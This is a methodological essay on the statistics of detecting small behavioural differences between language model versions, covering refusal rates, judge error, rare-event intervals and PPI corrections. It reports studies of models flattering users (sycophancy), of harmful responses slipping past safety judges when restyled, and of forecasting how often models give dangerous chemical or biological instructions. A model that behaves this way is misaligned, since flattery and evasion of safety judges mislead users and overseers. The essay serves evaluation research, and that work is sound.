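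The screening took about 120,000 responses, and each later test needs about 5,200 fewer as a result, so it takes about 23 versions to make up for the screening. That suits a company that tests many variants of one model, but not someone comparing a single pair.

Screening can also miss rare strong effects, because it selects prompts to which the old model gave varying responses, and such effects may appear on prompts that it always handled in the same way. If a retrained model starts to refuse every question about a medicine that its predecessor always discussed, the screened set may contain none of those questions. Even in the quantisation tests, 11% to 14% of the flips occurred on questions that the screening had removed. Keeping a random sample of the removed prompts is therefore sensible.

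### Prompts near a decision boundary

Prompts are most sensitive to small shifts when the model is close to undecided. Suppose that retraining changes the log-odds of refusal, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount on every prompt. If a refusal probability of 4% falls to 3%, one of 50% falls to 42.6%. When each model answers each prompt once and their responses are uncorrelated across prompts, detecting the one-point drop with 80% power takes about 5,300 prompts, and detecting the 7.4-point drop takes about 710. Responses vary more when the probability is near 50%, but the difference between the models grows faster than this noise. Real retraining affects some prompts more than others, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much choosing such prompts can help.

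Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, search for such prompts directly. Each of their prompts asks a model to choose between two ordinary words, *a* and *b*. The model assigns each word a score, called a logit, and the difference between the two logits is *m*. If retraining changes the model's parameters from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, then approximately

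*m*(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ *m*(θ₀) + *g* · Δ

where *g* is the gradient, which measures how strongly *m* responds to each parameter. The sign of *m* determines the word that the model picks. When *m*(θ₀) is close to zero, even a tiny *g* · Δ can reverse the choice.

The researchers keep a prompt if the original model's preference between the two words is within two percentage points of an even split (*m* between −0.08 and 0.08). One of the two words must also be the model's first choice out of its whole vocabulary. On one prompt, the original model slightly preferred "tie" to "jacket", with a probability of 50.44%, and a version retrained to write code chose "jacket".

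Zhang and colleagues tested whether such choices contain enough information to pass on a skill. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on 5,664 of the retrained model's one-word answers, none related to programming. On a programming test, this copy scored 5.34 points higher than one trained on the same words with the pairing between prompts and words disrupted (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 9.60). The flips therefore seem to reflect the retraining and not just random disturbance, although the interval is wide. The experiment doesn't measure how many prompts the selection would save when comparing two models.

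Reading off a preference of 50.44% requires access to the model's probabilities. Without it, researchers can only roughly estimate the refusal probability from repeated responses. If a model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, about one in eight sets of ten responses will contain four to six refusals, making the prompt look borderline.

### The price of selection

A selected set of prompts can show that two models differ, but not how much they differ in ordinary use. A refuses 25 percentage points more often than B on the 80 discordant prompts, but only one point more often on all 2,000. The direction of the difference may also be misleading if retraining made the model more lenient on borderline requests and stricter on some plainly harmless ones.

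Weighting can recover the rate in the original pool if researchers know how they selected the prompts. If 1,000 prompts in a pool of 10,000 are borderline, they could test all of those and a random 1,000 of the others, then count each result from the others nine times. The standard error is larger than the selected set alone would suggest. The weighted rate describes ordinary use only if the original pool does.

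The responses used to select prompts should also be separate from those used to compare the models. Suppose an analyst picks the 80 prompts that A refused and reuses those responses to score A. A's refusal rate is then 100% and B's is 37.5%, a gap that comes almost entirely from the selection. If every prompt had the same 4% chance of being refused, A would refuse only about three of the 80 on a second run.

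Fresh responses don't always remove the bias. A prompt may lie near A's boundary because A is unusually likely to refuse it, so B will tend to refuse it less often even if the two models have the same overall refusal rate. When A and B both descend from an older model, analysts can avoid this by selecting prompts based on that model's responses. Otherwise, they can take half of the prompts from near A's boundary and half from near B's. Zhang and colleagues select prompts using the common ancestor of the two models they later train or query, and they fix the list before seeing any of the retrained model's responses.

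### Graded scores and answer probabilities

Converting a graded score into a pass or fail discards information. If the pass mark is 0.5, a response that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as unchanged. Kübler and colleagues measured this loss on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the closest correct reference answer. The original Llama model averaged 59.22%, and a version with 8-bit weights averaged 58.21%.

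The researchers tested this drop on the graded scores with a permutation test. A program goes through the questions, randomly swapping the two models' scores or leaving them in place, and then recomputes the average difference. The p-value is roughly the share of many such shuffles in which the drop is at least as large as the real one, and here it was 0.0014. When the researchers first turned the scores into passes and fails at 0.5, the p-value rose to 0.047, about what one would expect from discarding two thirds of the questions. Counting only which model scored higher on each question gave 0.0018, nearly as good as the full scores. For the version with 4-bit weights, however, this count gave 0.023, while the permutation test gave 0.00001. Word overlap is a crude measure of truthfulness, which affects what the difference means but not how easily the test detects it.

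Answer probabilities can be even more sensitive. Before a model picks a word, it computes a probability for every word it might pick. If the answer is a single "yes" or "no", a researcher who can read these probabilities can record that one version gives "no" a 4% chance and the other 3%, without collecting many answers to estimate the difference. This removes the response noise, as unlimited repeated answers would, but the variation between prompts remains.

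Long responses are harder to measure, because no single word determines whether they count as a refusal. The probability that a response opens with an apology is a convenient substitute, but it may fall just because the new version declines in different words. Researchers also can't get these probabilities from many commercial models.

### Matched prompts with opposite opinions

Researchers can measure sycophancy by asking the same question twice with opposite opinions attached. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) follows a debate question with a sentence such as "It is certainly the case" in one version and "It is certainly not the case" in the other. The model must answer with one word. Because the facts stay the same, the researchers attribute any change in the answer to the user's stated opinion. They don't need an answer key or a judge model, whose errors would affect the result.

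Their score is

*S* = log₁₀[(*P*₊ + τ) / (*P*₋ + τ)]

where *P*₊ is the share of items on which the model gives a chosen reference answer, such as "yes", when the user favours it, and *P*₋ is the share when the user opposes it. The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the opinion made no difference overall, and a score of 1 means that it made the reference answer ten times as common.

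The study tested six models on 500 items from each of three sources: Reddit posts that ask who was at fault in a conflict, pairs of answers from which the model picks the better one, and debate questions. The prompts stated the user's opinion in twelve ways, combining three degrees of certainty with four kinds of sentence. On the Reddit posts, the average score ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which means the user's support made a guilty verdict 1.3 to 3.3 times as common. Scores were higher on the answer pairs, from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user, with an average of −0.06.

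Greater certainty usually raised the score, and confident instructions ("Consider that it is certainly the case") had the strongest effect. Bhalla and Gligorić write that the effect of instructions grew with certainty in every model, but their full results include exceptions. Llama 4 Scout, for example, scored 0.34, 0.58 and 0.53 on the Reddit posts as certainty rose.

The researchers also tried to reduce the effect. Telling the models not to be sycophantic made Llama more sycophantic. Its score on the debate questions at medium certainty fell from 0.97 to 0.07 when it was given ten worked examples of reasoning about how the model would answer if the user held the opposite view. A model that always gives the same answer would also score zero, so the researchers checked that the answers were still a mix of yes and no.

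The matched design suits small differences very well, but the logarithmic score does not, because a single answer can change it greatly. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, on the answer pairs. With 500 items, this corresponds to choosing the reference answer 467 times when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it. If Mistral had chosen the reference answer just once when the user opposed it, this score would have fallen to 2.67, and its average for the whole dataset would have fallen from 1.35 to 1.07.

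The confidence intervals do not account for this problem. Bhalla and Gligorić use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of 500 from the items already tested and recomputes the score each time. If none of the 500 items produced the reference answer, none of the new samples can either, so the interval stays narrow. Yet a true rate of 0.6% is compatible with zero cases in 500 and would give a score of about 2.2.

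The score also depends on which answer is the reference. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time when the user favours yes and 70% when the user opposes it. With "yes" as the reference, *S* is 0.11. With "no" as the reference, the rates are 30% and 10%, and *S* is 0.48.

For two similar models, the difference *P*₊ − *P*₋ is safer. It is 20 points in the last example whichever answer is the reference, and one changed answer in 500 always moves it by 0.2 points. Each item scores 1 if the answer follows the user both times, −1 if it goes against the user both times, and 0 if it stays the same. This cancels a general tendency to say yes, which a simple agreement rate would count as sycophancy. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on every item gives a paired comparison with an ordinary standard error.

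### When a finer scale adds noise

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared a binary label with a five-point scale in an audit of eight versions of Gemini. The 350 prompts included false premises, unethical proposals and requests for praise. The models answered them without special instructions, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer reasoning procedure, and the three conditions produced 8,830 responses. A judge model, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, labelled each response "challenged" or "agreed" and scored its sycophancy from 1 to 5.

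The yes-or-no verdict missed much of what the scores registered. When one user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", the response called the user a visionary and compared the invention to Leonardo's. The judge gave this response the maximum score of 5, yet its verdict was "challenged". The verdict flagged only 6% of the 1,760 responses that scored at least 3 but below 4.

The short instruction and the longer procedure also differed much more clearly on the scale than in the verdicts. The models challenged the user in 99.90% of responses with the short instruction and 99.39% with the longer procedure, and the average scores were 1.16 and 1.42. The average scores differ by about 16 standard errors and the verdict rates by about three. Both figures are too high because they treat repeated uses of the same 350 prompts as independent, but the scale's advantage is still clear.

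The verdict accounts for only 29% of the variance in the scores. The same judge gives both, and the other 71% contains any inconsistency in its scoring as well as real differences between responses. This doesn't support Keough's stronger claim that binary labels leave 71% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

The human ratings support the judge's verdicts more than its scores. Across 73 responses, the judge's verdict matched the human consensus 96% of the time, though it missed three of the nine responses that people considered sycophantic. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings was only 0.08 to 0.37, depending on the Gemini generation. Keough chose responses on which the judge's repeated votes diverged, so agreement on typical responses is probably higher. On the responses produced with the longer procedure, a second judge, DeepSeek V3, gave the same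 verdict as the first 91% of the time, but the correlation between their scores was 0.30.

The judge's three votes on each response were unanimous almost as often for Gemini 3.0 (97.0% of responses) as for the older Gemini models (97.5%). Agreement corrected for chance fell much further, from 0.88 for the older models to 0.49 for Gemini 3.0. Keough attributes this fall to subtler sycophancy, but chance-corrected agreement drops automatically when one label becomes rare. That may explain most of the fall, so it is weaker evidence of noise than it looks.

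A finer scale also registers small shifts in how the judge scores. Without special instructions, the average score was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. The rise for Gemini 2.5 is too large to be explained by a shift in the judge's scoring. The difference of 0.11 between Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 might be, because the gap between the judge's scores and DeepSeek's changed by 0.09 between those generations.

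Researchers can test whether a finer scale is worth using by scoring a pilot sample twice. If scores often change by a point the second time, the additional levels mostly reflect the judge's inconsistency. Researchers can also use both the scale and a yes-or-no label to score two models known to differ, and see which method separates them by more standard errors. They should choose between the two methods before looking at the models of interest.

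### Exact and Bayesian intervals for rare behaviour

When a behaviour is very rare, most tests produce few cases or none. With no cases, the standard error is zero and the usual confidence interval has no width, as if the test had proved that the behaviour never occurs.

A few cases are not enough to fix it. Suppose the true rate is 1% and each test has 300 prompts. About 5% of such tests produce no cases, and another 15% produce exactly one, so their interval ends at 0.985%, just below the true rate. Including the rare tests that produce nine or more cases, the supposed 95% interval misses the true rate about 20% of the time.

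Such intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider the approximation appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but find that it usually makes error bars far too narrow on small, specialised ones. For rare behaviours even thousands of prompts may be too few, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on how many times the behaviour occurs. A rate of 0.1% in 3,000 prompts gives three expected occurrences, the same as 1% in 300, and the interval fails about as often.

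An exact interval uses the binomial distribution itself. If a test finds *x* cases in *n* independent trials, the lower limit *p*_L and upper limit *p*_U of a 95% interval satisfy

P(*X* ≥ *x* | *p*_L) = 0.025 and P(*X* ≤ *x* | *p*_U) = 0.025

The interval contains every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. When *x* is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 0.12% for 3,000 trials. If only an upper limit matters, 0.05 replaces 0.025 and the limit is 0.10%. This one-sided limit is approximately 3/*n*. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, often more, so they can be wider than necessary.

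A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what rates seemed plausible before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, because after *x* cases in *n* trials the updated distribution is also beta, with parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + *n* − *x*. With a uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1) and no cases in 3,000 trials, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.10%, almost the same as the exact limit. With the Jeffreys prior (*a* = *b* = ½), which is also common, the limit is 0.064%. Because the prior matters when there are no cases, a report should state which one it used.

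Comparing two rare behaviours takes far more data than setting a limit on one. Telling a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% with 80% power takes

*n* = 2.80² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

independent prompts per model, with about 24 cases expected from one model and 47 from the other. Shared prompts help if both models tend to fail on the same ones. In the best case, where every prompt that triggers the behaviour in the better model also triggers it in the worse one, about 7,800 prompts are enough.

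### Forecasts from elicitation probabilities

A deployed model may receive millions of queries for each one in the test, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing can still appear in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion may both fail to produce the behaviour in a single trial.

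1. Draw *m* test queries from the same distribution as the queries expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high, so that the top query out of 1,000 has a share of about 1/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to these ten points.
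5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries in use. The forecast score is ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability as *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The paper prints a minus sign before *b*, apparently a slip.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches that of a Gumbel distribution, where ln *S* falls linearly as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the top query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.0045% and the top query in a thousand has one of 0.67%, so −ln *p* falls from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the top query in 10,000 will have a probability of 8%, and the top query in 100,000 will have one of 29%.

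From the forecast tail, Jones and colleagues calculate three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50% (it is not the same as the behaviour rate, which is an average over responses). The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one response shows the behaviour when each query gets one response:

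1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model being tested.

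The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

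The average error for the behaviour frequency was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method. In a more realistic but smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above 50% in 75% of cases.

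These forecasts are reliable only if test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use, but real attackers adapt their queries to the model. The ten highest scores must also lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight. With so few points, the forecast can change noticeably from one test set to another. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, which is still far from billions of queries, and they give no uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts.

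These forecasts are too coarse to show that one model has twice the risk of another. In a related comparison in the study, the researchers predicted which of two models would write the more effective attack queries for a fixed budget. Their forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

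The elicitation probabilities are more useful for detecting small differences than the forecasts built on them. Two versions of a model may both show no bad behaviour in 1,000 responses, yet one may have higher elicitation probabilities on most of the same queries. Researchers can measure this difference by comparing the probabilities query by query, ideally as logarithms so that a few large values don't dominate. They still have to check full responses, because retraining can make a model less likely to produce one harmful sentence but more likely to express the same content in other words.

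## How classification errors hide or create a difference

In the running example, we assumed that every label was correct. If the classifier makes mistakes equally often for both models, the measured difference shrinks. If it makes them more often for one model, the measured difference can be far too large or have the wrong sign.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let π be a model's true refusal rate on the prompts, also known as the prevalence. The classifier's sensitivity, Se, is the share of true refusals that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of non-refusals that it leaves unflagged. Every flagged response is either a refusal that the classifier caught or an answer that it flagged by mistake, so the observed rate is

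*r* = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 for both models. Model A truly refuses 4% of the prompts. Detected refusals add 3.6 percentage points to its observed rate and false positives add 1.92, for a total of 5.52%. Model B truly refuses 3%, and its observed rate is 2.7 + 1.94 = 4.64%. Both observed rates are too high, and the difference between them has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.88.

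The factor of 0.88 is Youden's index, *J* = Se + Sp − 1. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags responses at random. When the classifier has the same error rates on both models' responses, the observed difference is *J* times the true difference.

The mistakes also add noise. If they are independent between the two models, the expected number of discordant pairs rises from 80 to about 150, and the paired z-score falls from 2.24 to 1.44. Detecting a true difference of one point with 80% power then takes about 7,600 prompts instead of 3,130.

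Simple classifiers can be much worse than this. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a keyword rule with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The rule looked for 31 phrases such as "I cannot" and missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Of the responses it flagged, 93% were refusals, which implies about four false positives among the 106 non-refusals. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.56 and its specificity about 0.96, enough to shrink a one-point difference to about half a point. Judge models can be even worse. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* tested 14 of them on feedback written by other models. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so *J* was only about 0.2.

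When a behaviour is rare, a classifier can agree with people at a high rate and still fail to detect it. A classifier that never flags anything agrees with perfect human labels on 96% of A's responses, although its *J* is zero. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the same problem in a dataset where 89% of the items have the top score, so a judge that always gave that score would pass a test of agreement. Sensitivity and specificity should therefore be reported separately.

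### Errors that differ between models

Now suppose that the specificity is 0.97 for model B only. B's observed rate becomes 2.7 + 2.91 = 5.61%, so B seems to refuse slightly more than A. In general,

*r*_A − *r*_B = *J*_A(π_A − π_B) + π_B(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − π_B)(Sp_A − Sp_B)

The first term is the true difference after shrinkage, and the rest comes from differences in the classifier's error rates between A and B. Since B refuses only 3% of the prompts, a one-point gap in specificity shifts the result by 0.97 points, while a one-point gap in sensitivity shifts it by 0.03. A specificity gap of 0.9 points is enough to cancel the difference between A and B, but a sensitivity gap would have to be 29 points to do the same.

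Classification error that varies between models is the main danger in measuring small differences, because a larger test does not reduce it and only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. A judge model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's labels put it 12.7 points lower (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. This gap in sensitivity was larger than the gap in specificity, although Fiedler emphasises the judge's low specificity on Gemma's responses.

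Style is one likely cause of such gaps, since retraining changes how a model writes as well as what it refuses. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), researchers had a model rewrite responses in other styles and tested several safety judges, which label responses as harmful or harmless. A human annotator gave the rewritten responses almost the same labels as the originals. But when responses were rewritten in a storytelling style, the share of harmful responses that the judges missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding a single sentence changed 8% to 20% of the verdicts of susceptible judges, while one widely deployed safety filter was immune. The paper recommends restyling the responses in an evaluation, scoring them again and publishing the share of labels that change. When two models are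 being compared, this share is most useful if reported separately for each.

Apologies and offers to help with something else often accompany a refusal. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests whether they influence safety judges. If a new version of a model apologises more, a judge could label more of its responses as refusals even if the model answers just as many requests.

Hedged answers cause a similar problem. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three of the researchers labelled 50 responses that a panel of three classifiers had also labelled. The panel caught every refusal, but it also flagged five responses that the researchers had judged, two to one, not to be refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of eight errors were also false positives. If most false positives are borderline answers, a version that adds more caveats will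 produce more false positives, and its observed refusal rate will rise even if it still gives users what they asked for.

To test whether a response's length affects a judge's score, researchers can vary the length while keeping the content fixed. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes having the same judge score a terse refusal and a padded one for each prompt. Among 998 refusals written by the models, longer ones scored as slightly more harmful (correlation 0.21), so length did not explain the study's reported improvement in safety. The padded refusals are the better test, because long refusals written by the models may contain more harmful detail.

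A judge's errors can also depend on how similar it is to the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own family, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. The paper recommends measuring error rates for each pair of judge and model. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents regression models that estimate the scores together with a judge's preference for its own family or for long responses, but demonstrates them only on simulated data.

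Finally, the judge may change between runs. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares twelve versions of the instructions given to one judge model. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording alone, with the same structure and framing, moved the rate by up to 20 percentage points. Other models' rates moved less, so the wording affected the differences between models as well as the overall level. An update to the judge model could have the same effect. Researchers should therefore run both models' responses through the same judge in one run, in random order, even if the older model already has labels from an earlier run. If the judge has to change, they can measure the new one's error rates on responses that people have already labelled.

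### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the equation for the observed rate:

π̂ = (*r* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.0552 − 0.02)/0.88 = 4%. For model B, where specificity is lower, it gives (0.0561 − 0.03)/0.87 = 3%. The correction restores the right order only because it uses each model's own error rates.

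Those rates have to come from a validation sample, which consists of responses that both people and the classifier have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

Var(π̂) = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of responses with only a classifier label, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of non-refusals and refusals in the validation sample. The first term is the sampling error of the observed rate, the other two come from uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity, and dividing by *J*² inflates all three. If the error rates were known exactly, model A's corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.58 points with 2,000 responses. If they come from 200 randomly chosen responses, about 192 of them non-refusals, the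 standard error is 1.34 points and the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.6%.

Most of the extra width comes from specificity. Estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within half a point takes

*m*₀ = 1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.005² ≈ 3,000

human-labelled non-refusals for each model. Even then, uncertainty about the two specificities alone leaves a margin of about 0.8 points on the corrected difference. The annotators for *FalseReject* (2025), a study of over-refusal, took 73 seconds per response on average, so one person would need about 60 hours for each model. In the running example this would be pointless, because each model gave only 2,000 responses and people could simply label all of them.

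Published validation samples are much smaller. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* used 200 responses, *FalseReject* used 500, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used 50. Of the 30 non-refusals among those 50, the panel left 25 unflagged, a specificity of 83% (exact 95% interval 65% to 94%). Samples of these sizes can expose a bad classifier, but they cannot show that its specificity for two models differs by less than a percentage point.

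The correction works well for larger differences. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw labels almost never did. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and repeated this with 100 random splits. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but their half-widths were 9 to 13 points.

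When prompts are related, the interval also has to account for clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a bootstrap that does this for a classifier of similar review comments. Each round resamples whole papers and draws a new sensitivity and specificity, based on validation results of 61 out of 70 and 91 out of 94. The correction uses these new values, so the final interval reflects sampling error in both the papers and the validation results.

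With too few labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on a film catalogue from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. The formula also can't help when the classifier flags nothing. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected rate was zero or less whatever the specificity.

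Researchers can save labels by using one set of error rates for both models, but the correction then enlarges any error that differs between the models instead of removing it, because the corrected difference is (*r*_A − *r*_B)/*J*. In Fiedler's biology test, applying Qwen's error rates to both models moved the estimate from −12.7 to −33.0 points, although the true difference was +4.8. Separate error rates gave an estimate of −0.2, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8.

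Checking first whether *J* differs significantly between the models is not enough either. On the mathematics questions, *J* did not differ significantly and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating sensitivity from specificity:

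1. The judge labels all of a model's responses. For model A, it flags 5.52%.
2. People label a random sample of the same responses.
3. In that sample, the analyst subtracts the human refusal rate from the judge's. On average, the judge's rate is 1.52 points higher.
4. The analyst subtracts this error from the judge's rate on all responses, which leaves 4%.

To compare two models, the analyst applies the same steps to the difference between their labels on each prompt. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge makes different errors on the two models, as long as the labelled sample is random and includes responses from both. Its uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts and from the variation of the judge's errors in the labelled sample.

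If the judge is poor, subtracting its errors adds more noise than its labels remove. A refined version, PPI++, reduces the judge's influence:

π̂ = *H* + λ(*r*_all − *r*_sample)

Here *H* is the refusal rate according to human labels in the labelled sample, and *r*_all and *r*_sample are the refusal rates according to the judge on all responses and on that sample. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The analyst chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, so an uninformative judge gets a weight close to zero.

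*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in simulations with 2,000 responses, of which 20 to 200 had human labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

The researchers then took three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 votes each, and used a tenth of the votes as human labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average width of a 90% interval for the win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points. PPI++ therefore gave narrower intervals than the other corrections, but there is no sign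 that adding the judges' labels improved on using the human labels alone.

PPI++ also had the best results in Fiedler's tests, though they were far from precise. In mathematics, it estimated a difference of −0.9 points (−8.4 to +5.9) when the true difference was 0.3. In biology, it got the direction right but estimated 14.9 points (5.9 to 23.7) instead of 4.8. Because the judge was so poor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the human-labelled questions, so an unlucky sample of them could explain the error.

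*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels support. This adds a small bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when the researchers also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. The method is risky for measuring small differences, because the bias may not be the same for both models.

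### Making the human labels reliable

Annotators should not know how the judge labelled a response or which model wrote it. The labelling form for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper concedes that this makes people more likely to agree with it. The annotator for the *Door-in-the-Face* study saw the responses in shuffled order, without the model's name, the judge's verdict or the reason they were selected.

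Blind labelling can be undone if the labels are revised after being compared with the judge's. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented code, labelled 138 responses blind, re-examined every disagreement with the judge, and reported 94% agreement with the revised labels. This procedure corrects human mistakes only where the judge disagreed, so mistakes that the person and the judge share remain. Re-examining a random sample of the agreements as well would make the check fairer.

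People also disagree with each other. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals and 79% of full answers, but on only 49% of partial refusals. Written rules help with such cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply that stays on topic but leaves out the harmful specifics as a refusal, and a request for missing information as ambiguous. If the difference between two models depends on how partial answers are counted, a report should give the result with them counted as refusals and with them counted as answers.

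Human errors also distort the judge's apparent error rates. Suppose that annotators miss 5% of refusals and label 1% of ordinary answers as refusals. If the true refusal rate is 4%, a fifth of the responses they label as refusals are ordinary answers, so a judge with a true sensitivity of 0.90 appears to have a sensitivity of 0.72. The corrections then recover the annotators' rate of 4.8%, not the true 4%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula that removes this error if the annotators' own error rates are known. The formula assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for borderline responses that confuse both.

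### Choosing which responses people label

Random samples contain few cases of a rare behaviour. Only about 24 of 600 responses from model A are refusals, for example. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. A common way to find such responses is to run two classifiers and oversample the responses they disagree on. As with borderline prompts, the results then need weighting. If people label every disagreement but only one in ten of the other responses, each label from the other responses counts ten times.

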